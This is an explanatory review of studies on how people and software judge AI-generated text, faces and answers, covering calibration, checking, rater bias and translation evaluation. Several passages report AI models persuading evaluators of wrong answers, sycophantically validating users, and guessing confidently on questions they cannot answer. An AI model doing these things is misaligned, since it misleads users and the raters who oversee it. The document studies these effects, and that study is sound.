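People who misjudge AI text often have reasons that other people tend to share. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) examined self-descriptions written for purposes such as job applications and dating profiles. Participants could not reliably tell which ones AI had written. They noticed some real differences but also took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in the AI text. In three further experiments, the researchers showed that AI text can be tailored to such beliefs so that readers find it "more human than human."

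Judges who share a mistaken belief will agree on the wrong answer. In a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, all 200 experienced teachers read the same poor essay by ChatGPT, and 89% attributed it to a student. A teacher who asked a colleague for a second opinion would usually have heard the same wrong answer. A majority vote would have been even less accurate than a single teacher. If each teacher has an 11% chance of being right, a majority of five teachers chosen at random will be right only about 1% of the time.

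Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless there is reason to think their errors are unrelated. A researcher who measured only how much the teachers agreed, without knowing where that essay came from, would have concluded that they were reliable.

### AI-generated faces

People have made a similar error with pictures of faces. Many experiments used faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images that a second network cannot easily distinguish from real photographs. Miller and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judged such faces to be real more often than they did real faces, an effect known as AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* summarises their explanation that the AI faces looked more average and familiar and were less memorable, and that viewers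 mistook these qualities for signs of a real person.

The effect does not hold for all AI-generated faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports the opposite result, that people judged real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones. That experiment used diffusion models rather than GANs, and it included Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, whereas Miller and colleagues had used only White faces. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The newer experiment's real faces also looked less distinctive than its synthetic ones, so viewers who took ordinary-looking faces to be real would often have been right.

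Even thoughtful viewers find it hard to calibrate their confidence, because the impression that a face looks real was misleading with one generator and helpful with another. People who see a profile picture online rarely know which generator, if any, produced it.

### Confident errors and the effect of feedback

In the studies of teachers, confidence did not predict accuracy. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found a group of people who were less accurate when they were more confident. They took Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to scientific writing, and asked GPT-4o to continue the opening of each in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the model's continuation with about 100 words of the real one. In one of the AI passages, a mycologist lists at length what he loves about mushrooms.

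The 255 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24. Each judged 17 pairs of texts, choosing the one they thought a human had written and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. A random half learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

| | No feedback until the end | Feedback after each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 55.5% (52.0–58.4%) | 65.1% (62.2–67.7%) |
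| Mean confidence, out of 7 | 4.30 | 4.19 |
| Change in the odds of being right per extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% (not significant) |

Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt surest, and were right less than half the time at the highest confidence level. For example, if the odds of being right fall by 13% with each extra point of confidence, someone who is right 60% of the time at the lowest level would be right only about 39% of the time at the highest.

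One likely source of confident errors was participants' tendency to assume that a person had written the more readable text in each pair. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times higher when they found the human text easier than when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the odds were three to four times higher, so feedback weakened the assumption but did not remove it. Readability probably does not fully explain the confident errors, because more confident answers were still less accurate after Milička and colleagues controlled for which text each participant found easier.

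The Czech readers assumed that smoother texts were written by people, while the experienced teachers assumed that poorer essays were written by students. Both assumptions make some sense, since many of the Czech texts came from published authors and the teachers were thinking of teenagers writing in a foreign language.

Participants who received feedback saw their odds of being right rise by about 5% with each pair, more than doubling over the session. The group without feedback did not improve. Several people in that group were repeatedly wrong, probably because they were following a bad rule and nothing prompted them to drop it. No one in the feedback group showed this pattern.

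Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback improved calibration as well as accuracy. Participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale rather than as a probability, so the ratings cannot show exactly how overconfident anyone was. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups. If participants were overconfident to begin with, feedback narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making them right more often, not by lowering their confidence.

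Feedback changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy: the slopes in the two groups differ by more than three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Feedback clearly stopped confidence from being misleading, but the evidence that it made confidence useful is weaker, because the slope in the feedback group was not reliably above zero. All the AI text came from one model on one setting, so participants may have learned patterns specific to that model and might have to learn new ones for another.

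### Frequent users who detect AI text well

The strongest evidence that some people can detect AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models given the same headlines. For each article, the freelancers judged whether AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their answer in a paragraph. Five of them regularly used language models for writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

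Four other freelancers, who did not use language models for writing, judged only the first 60 articles. The table compares the two groups on those 60.

| | Less experienced (4 people) | Experienced (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The less experienced group performed close to chance, while the experienced group was right about 94% of the time. Their confidence differed by barely a third of a point, so someone choosing between these people by how sure they sounded would have had difficulty picking the accurate ones.

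The annotators' explanations help explain the difference in accuracy. The less experienced annotators suspected any unusual or elegant word, while the experienced ones looked for words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less experienced group also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true, and took a neutral tone as a sign of AI even though it is common in news writing.

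The five experts averaged 28 errors each over the 300 articles, ranging from 12 to 64. Their vote did much better because they noticed different things. For example, only one of them spotted that most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been wrong on one or two articles, which is close to what happened. A vote adopts the judges' most common answer, which was usually right for these experts but would have been wrong for the teachers who read ChatGPT's poor essay.

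The articles became harder to judge over the five rounds. In the fourth, Russell and colleagues switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and in the fifth they told it to avoid the signs the experts had described. Four of the five experts still did well. The other's detection rate fell from 93% of the AI articles in the third round to 17% in the fourth and zero in the fifth, because this expert took contractions and slang as proof of a human author. The group's average confidence fell in the fourth round, and in the fifth the experts gave about 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence rating. As a group, the experts noticed that the task had become harder, a kind of self-knowledge that the less experienced annotators did not show.

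### Practice or selection

Selection played a large part in the result of Russell and colleagues' paper, whose title suggests that using ChatGPT makes people good detectors. In a pilot with five annotators, only one, who edited AI-generated text every day, did well. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the pilot group had misjudged. The five people who got at least four right went on to the full set of 60. Four of them scored at least 90% and became the experts, along with the pilot's best performer.

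Six of the ten experienced recruits did not make the group, and its score on the first 60 articles was high partly because members had to score well to join. The skill is still real, since nobody scores 90% on 60 articles by guessing, and the experts' vote was wrong on only one of the 240 new articles that followed. Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human performance. Their result shows that some people can detect this kind of text very well, but not how well the typical frequent user would do.

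It is less clear whether experience produced the skill. Four of the ten experienced recruits met the standard, and none of the four less experienced annotators did. But if the four successes had been spread at random among those 14 people, all four would have been recruits about one time in five. The recruits also had to pass an extra test, which may have excluded some capable people, so the comparison could understate the benefit of experience.

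The experts' skill does not seem to come from using language models often. One of the less experienced annotators used them daily, for work in finance and operations, while three of the five experts used them only weekly. Milička and colleagues also found that frequent users were no better at their task, and Waltzer and colleagues found a similar result for ChatGPT. The experts mostly worked as editors, proofreaders and writers. Someone who edits AI drafts reads them closely while knowing that AI wrote them, which resembles the feedback in the Czech experiment, so this kind of practice could plausibly build real skill. An experiment that trained randomly chosen people in such work would test this more directly.

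The experts also worked in favourable conditions. They read whole articles of several hundred words, had days to finish a batch and had to justify every verdict, while the Czech participants saw 100-word extracts. But the less experienced annotators had the same articles and the same task, so those conditions alone were not enough to make judges accurate.

### Software that detects AI text

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Anthropic's Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for this. The author was later cleared. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *Frontier models need only one text* and argue that *Granta* asked a model only a few months too early.

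General-purpose models used to be poor at this task. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to judge their articles, it found 71% of the AI-generated ones overall but only 7% of those written by o1-pro to avoid detection. Pangram, a commercial detector, already did about as well as the five experts' vote.

Desai and colleagues tested current models on 36,427 documents, including news, fiction and student essays. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of the detector Pangram each found 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with an average accuracy of 55%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. One of the researchers works for the company behind Pangram, but the main finding is that general models now match its product, which hardly favours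 the company.

The experienced teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' study mistook 27% of student essays for AI writing, while Gemini 4 Carbon mistook about 0.01% of human texts. The gap is large even allowing for the different texts. Desai and colleagues tested only software, so there is no equally direct comparison with Russell and colleagues' experts.

Current detectors are weaker on mixed authorship. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or revised the wording, Gemini 4 Carbon classified the prose as AI in 81% of cases. Some of those texts had only about 2% of their words changed, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to call them AI-written. Gemini also flagged as AI 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but people may not have written all of those articles.

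Models can also give bad reasons for their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used that argument about AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, about as many as when they ran the same prompt twice. The model apparently cited the date without relying on it much.

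Desai and colleagues asked models to estimate how much of a text AI had produced, but did not measure their confidence in judging whether a text was human or AI. They did measure confidence on a harder task, naming who wrote an unsigned text. On public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 was 17% confident on average and right 27% of the time, making it underconfident by 10 points. Its confidence also had good resolution. When it was at least 25% confident, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, had the highest average confidence of the models tested but did very poorly at naming authors. AI judges therefore do not all know how reliable they are, and Fable's results on naming authors do not establish how well it would recognize its own errors in detecting AI text.

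## Checking whether an AI answer is correct

Unlike judges in detection experiments, people who doubt an AI's answer can often check it, for example by looking up a date, redoing a calculation or running a piece of code. How well they verify answers therefore depends on whether they check as well as on their judgment, and overconfidence can make them stop too early.

### How people decide whether to check

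Suppose someone planning a trip asks a chatbot which museums in Lisbon open on Mondays. She reads the answer, looks up anything that seems doubtful, and stops when she feels sure enough to set off. Her first impression of the answer affects what she checks, because she is unlikely to look up a claim that never seemed doubtful.

A simple model shows where confidence comes in. Let p be her belief that the answer is right, as a probability, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth doing when

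(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a check takes a judge 3 minutes and a wrong answer would waste 30. She should check whenever the probability that the answer is right is below 90%. If answers of this kind are right 80% of the time, skipping the check wastes 6 minutes on average, twice as long as the check takes. But if she is 95% sure the answer is right, she expects to lose only 1.5 minutes, so she doesn't check.

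Checking is less worthwhile when time is short. If each minute matters twice as much to her because her train is about to leave, she should check only when p is below 80%. Skipping a check in a hurry can therefore be reasonable and is not in itself a sign of overconfidence, though it leaves more decisions to first impressions.

People's first impression of an answer depends partly on how easily it reads. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) links this to older research in which students became strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially novices. A language model can write just as fluently when its facts are wrong, so fluency is a poor reason to skip a check.

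People ask for advice less when they are confident in themselves and more when they are confident in the adviser, according to research summarised in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025). Someone who trusts a chatbot might therefore check its answer by asking it again, which is a weak test if the chatbot repeats its mistakes.

### People's belief in an answer and the model's own confidence

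In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the model's confidence and with whether the answers were correct. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it produces text. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

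The participants were US adults recruited online, and each judged answers to 40 questions. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from a test of school and professional subjects that most participants knew little about, and participants judging trivia answers were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore mostly measured first impressions, rather than the judgments people might reach after checking an answer.

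Steyvers and colleagues named two differences between people's confidence and models' confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration, which the table shows as expected calibration error (lower is better). The discrimination gap is the difference in resolution, which they measured with the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

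| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
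| AUC: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

When people read ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model had written them. The models' own confidence was a much better predictor of which answers were right.

The calibration results are less uniform. People clearly believed too many of the multiple-choice answers, but the gap for trivia was small, and GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident. The hard-easy effect also made people look more overconfident, because Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the resulting sets were unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 63% to 55%. Hard questions affect the resolution results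 less, because AUC does not depend directly on the share of correct answers.

Participants judged the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. When they overruled it, the model had been right in 39% of cases and their own choice was right in 33%. If agreeing counts as approving, these figures imply that participants approved about 86% of the correct answers (s) and 78% of the wrong ones (f). That gives a d′ of roughly 0.3, meaning they were only slightly able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

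### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. They also varied the length of the responses. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

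People believed answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, not a meaningful difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. A specialist who could follow the reasoning might get more from a long explanation than these participants did.

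The explanations used each wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to that confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%. In these ratings, people's calibration and resolution were both better than with ordinary explanations, as the table shows.

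This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently honest. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, which for GPT-3.5 was an AUC of 0.69. The average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Honest wording helped participants see when to doubt the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they did not know enough to correct the model. It could help more outside the laboratory, where people can look up an answer they doubt.

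How much it could help for a model to state its doubts also depends on the model's resolution, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In its example, a well-calibrated model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A model that stated its uncertainty honestly would similarly express doubt about many correct answers.

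It is not clear why models write such assured explanations when their internal confidence is fairly informative. Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Preference-based training may be responsible, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and models trained on those preferences could become better at persuading evaluators of wrong answers. Or a model that has committed to an answer may simply produce text that fits it.

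### Confidence that people read into machines

People may also assume that a machine is confident when nothing in its behaviour suggests it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked participants to watch a person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. The person and the robot were equally accurate and fast, but the robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46.

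The difference remained when the researchers removed the choosers' pictures and changed only a label, from "another participant" to "a computer algorithm". It was smaller when the choosers decided which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when they named the emotion on a face. People seem to judge machines more favorably mainly on tasks they expect machines to do well.

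Participants also took quick choices as a sign of confidence. That makes sense when judging people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but a chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and on how busy the service is.

In another experiment, participants made their own choice, saw an adviser's, and could then switch. When the choices differed, participants' odds of switching were about four times as high if the adviser was an algorithm. So their extra trust in machines affected their own choices as well as their ratings of the choosers.

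A further experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the effect. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident, by about four points. It is reasonable to let a good record influence expectations, but participants in the earlier experiments favoured the machine without having seen such a record. The experiments used simple choices rather than written answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

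### Judging one's own results after using ChatGPT

Someone who solves problems with a chatbot has to check an answer that is partly their own and partly the chatbot's. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the US 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with GPT-4o in a window beside them. Participants had to send at least one message about each problem, and a button let them copy the problem to paste into the chat.

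| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Participants' expected score with ChatGPT, before starting | 16.0 |
| Actual score with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| Participants' estimate of that score afterwards | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone, actual | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT alone, participants' estimate afterwards | 17.7 |
| People without AI in an earlier study, actual | 9.5 |
| Participants' own score without AI, their estimate afterwards | 11.6 |

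On average, participants overestimated their score by 3.5 points. Nobody scored more than 16, which was below the average estimate. Participants also overestimated by about 4 points what ChatGPT would have scored alone, so much of their error may have come from misjudging the tool rather than themselves.

Doing the task did not correct the expectations of Fernandes and colleagues' participants, who raised their average estimate slightly afterwards. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which people made predictions or identified drawings without AI help, then lowered their estimates. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically report about 16. The tasks differ, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that people normally notice they are doing badly because they struggle, and ChatGPT spared its users that struggle.

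Participants had little idea which of their answers were wrong. On a 100-point scale, their confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. This is close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading ordinary explanations.

The first experiment had no control group. The figure of 9.5 comes from 3,543 people whom other researchers had tested without AI and reported on in 2021, so differences between the samples could explain part of the gain from using ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 452 people, including a group that worked without AI. They also paid participants for judging their own performance accurately. They report the same pattern, which suggests that careless estimates were not its main cause.

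The study offers only thin evidence for the link that attracted attention, between AI literacy and worse self-assessment. Of the three parts of its questionnaire, only technical understanding of AI was reliably related to how much participants overestimated themselves. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Technical understanding was unrelated to their actual scores. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who do that generously may rate their test results generously too, so the correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone a worse judge.

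Working with AI does not always lead people to overestimate their results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-point final test, and every group guessed too low on average. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points and the group with AI alone by 0.53, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

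### Stopping too soon

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary of the logic-problem study, warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. Some people may stop there because they already feel sure. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities in which AI advice raised people's confidence from 30% to 76% while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Participants could answer "I don't know", and did so 44% of the time without AI but 3% of the time with AI advice. Paying them for good performance barely helped.

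Accuracy could hardly have fallen that far unless the advice was mostly wrong, and ordinary chatbots are right much more often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how overconfident people are in everyday use. It does show that bad advice can remove justified doubts, and without doubts, people have no reason to keep checking.

### Checking code and software designs

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave programmers several security-related tasks. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities.

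*Lost at C* (2023), by Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect on security. Students who wrote a C program with an AI assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The task and the language may explain the difference. Both experiments used models that are now outdated, so neither shows how secure AI-assisted code is today. Developers may still be overconfident about the security of code they write with newer models, and they can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them.

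Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, followed 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney through a semester of coursework, mostly on requirements and design rather than programming. Students kept journals of their exchanges with AI tools. For each of 962 exchanges, they recorded whether the output was perfect, had minor flaws or had major errors, and rated their confidence in that assessment on a five-point scale.

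The students rated 82% of the outputs perfect, 17% slightly flawed and 0.5% seriously wrong. Shakiba and Chaffey did not check whether these ratings were right, so the study cannot show whether the students were overconfident. The journal also gave students a reason to choose "perfect", because they had to describe what they had done about the problem if they chose any other rating.

Students were less confident when they noticed small flaws. Shakiba and Chaffey compared ratings made by the same student and found that confidence was 0.43 points lower for slightly flawed outputs than for perfect ones. Fluency, by contrast, raises confidence. One small mistake may make readers wonder what else they have missed, while an answer with no visible faults gives them little reason to question their assessment.

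The cause could also run the other way, since students who felt unsure about a topic may have chosen "minor flaws" to be cautious. The comparison within students includes only the 25 who used both ratings. Average confidence was high (4.6) for the five outputs with major errors, but five cases are too few to show whether obvious errors are easier to judge.

The journals also give some idea of what the students looked for. In 74% of the 172 interventions they described, the problem was that the output didn't suit the project, for instance because it was too generic. Only 17% involved something the student thought was incorrect, and students brought in outside evidence, such as documents or references, in just eight cases (5%). They may have checked facts without recording it, especially for outputs they rated perfect. Still, judging that an answer suits a project doesn't establish that it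 is true.

### How often current models guess

Checking would matter less if models reliably flagged questions they could not answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on factual questions that they cannot answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra reversed a small part of that improvement.

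The 59% is the share of wrong guesses among only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't answer correctly. If it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 18 of the other 30 and decline to answer 12, so 18 of its 88 answers (20%) would be wrong. If it answered 90 correctly, only about 6 of its 96 answers would be wrong. The rate also doesn't account for how the model words its guesses, and a guess is less likely to mislead if the model presents it as a guess.

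Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes models' habit of attempting every question partly to the way most tests score them. A test that rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones gives developers a reason to build models this way. Artificial Analysis's own test deducts points for wrong answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra also knows a great deal, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly on the same test. This makes its remaining errors harder to catch. If 94% of its answers on some subject are right, the traveller in the earlier example would lose less than two minutes on average by trusting an answer, so spending three minutes checking each one would not be worthwhile. She would have to recognise the few answers that need checking, but people's resolution in these experiments was poor.

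## Rating quality: crowd workers, users and experts

Someone has to judge which of two travel itineraries is better, because the answer can't be looked up like a museum's opening hours. Researchers know a lot about the errors raters make, but much less about whether raters realise when they are likely to be wrong, because most studies do not seem to include a question about confidence.

### Forms of rating

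Suppose two chatbots have each written a one-page summary of a council's new parking rules. A rater can score each summary, for example from 1 to 5. Scores are easy to average, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. In a pairwise choice, the rater only picks the better summary. This avoids distortion from strict or lenient raters, but the winner may still be a bad summary. In rubric grading, the rater awards points for each item on a list, such as "gives the date the rules take effect" or "mentions the exemption for residents". A rubric makes clear why one summary scored higher, but faults that its writer did not foresee don't affect the score, and the rater still has to check each item correctly.

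*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long computer-generated texts. Yes-or-no judgments were the most common form (26% of papers), followed closely by pairwise choices, scales with ordered verbal options, and numeric scores. Among the papers that gave the figures, the median had three raters and 170 samples. Of the papers that described their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

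### What agreement between raters shows

When a rating has no undisputed right answer, researchers often measure how far raters agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who each approve 90% of outputs at random will still agree 82% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When Mei and colleagues tested their own team on yes-or-no questions about papers, its members agreed 81% of the time and kappa was 0.51. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance.

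Agreement has a simple relationship with accuracy if one output really is better and raters' errors are unrelated. If each rater picks the better output with probability q, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Two raters who are each right 80% of the time will agree 68% of the time, but so will two raters who are each right only 20% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot distinguish good judges from badly misled ones. Shared errors can push agreement even higher, as they did among the experienced teachers who read ChatGPT's poor essay.

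Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because raters may be careless, the instructions may be unclear, or people may want different things from a summary. Mei and colleagues therefore do not treat a published agreement figure as enough to show that an evaluation is good. Only 46% of the papers they reviewed gave one, 9% reported statistical metrics, and none calculated in advance how many judgments the study needed.

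Agreement between raters also doesn't measure their confidence, because three raters can agree while all feeling unsure, or split two to one while each feels certain. There seems to be no reliable count of how often researchers record raters' confidence. Mei and colleagues give figures for instructions, payment and many other practices, but none for confidence. Most of the evidence on rating therefore shows what raters get wrong, but not whether they were overconfident.

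### Assertive wording

Crowd workers are more likely to overlook a false statement when the text sounds authoritative. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo demonstrated this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using models that are now obsolete, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. They hired native English speakers through an online platform to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

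In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and a separate group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and claims that did not match the source material lowered it much less. Workers agreed least about factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. The researchers point out that checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

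The workers' general impression of a text also affected how they judged its facts. To test whether workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different request. The workers passed the test, scoring these below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses, even though the mismatch did not make the facts less true and the instructions told workers to judge facts in absolute terms.

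The second experiment varied the tone with hidden instructions for the models to respond either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set for each kind of error. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was largest for assertive texts and smallest for cautious ones. The crowd workers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably in part because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

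Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this does not prove that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although they concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Workers marked each error as present or absent, so the experiment measured which errors they missed, not how sure they were. The effect probably persists with newer models, since people in more recent experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also believed answers more when the wording was more confident.

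### Agreement with the user's views

On public leaderboards and in chatbot apps, the rater is often the user who asked the question, and may favour an answer because it shares their opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, examined this in a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two AI replies. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice with the others held constant.

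Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Raters also favored truthful replies, so they did not simply reward flattery. These choices date from an early generation of chatbots. Preferring agreement is also a mistake only when the user is wrong. Someone who correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun should prefer the reply that agrees.

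*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes this into account by grading replies in three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, according to whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more flattering or validating behaviour in preferred replies across four datasets. The newer evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some raters, on some topics, give extra credit for agreement that the facts do not justify, rather than the general claim that people reward flattery.

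People may also fail to notice sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A user who sees an agreeable chatbot as neutral has no obvious reason to discount its agreement. This is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, because trusting a chatbot is not the same as being confident in one's own rating.

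### Machine translation and the choice of judges

Machine translation shows unusually clearly that a conclusion about AI can depend on who rates the output. In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had matched human translators, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Under this definition, careless raters make parity easier to claim, because noisy scores can hide a real difference.

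Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's translations with human ones. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they judged the machine's version more accurate 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole documents, they chose the machine's version 37% of the time and the human's 52%. On fluency, they preferred the human translations in both settings.

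Raters who see a whole document can catch errors that no single sentence contains. For instance, a system might translate a company's name differently in two sentences, and each sentence would look fine to someone who never saw the other.

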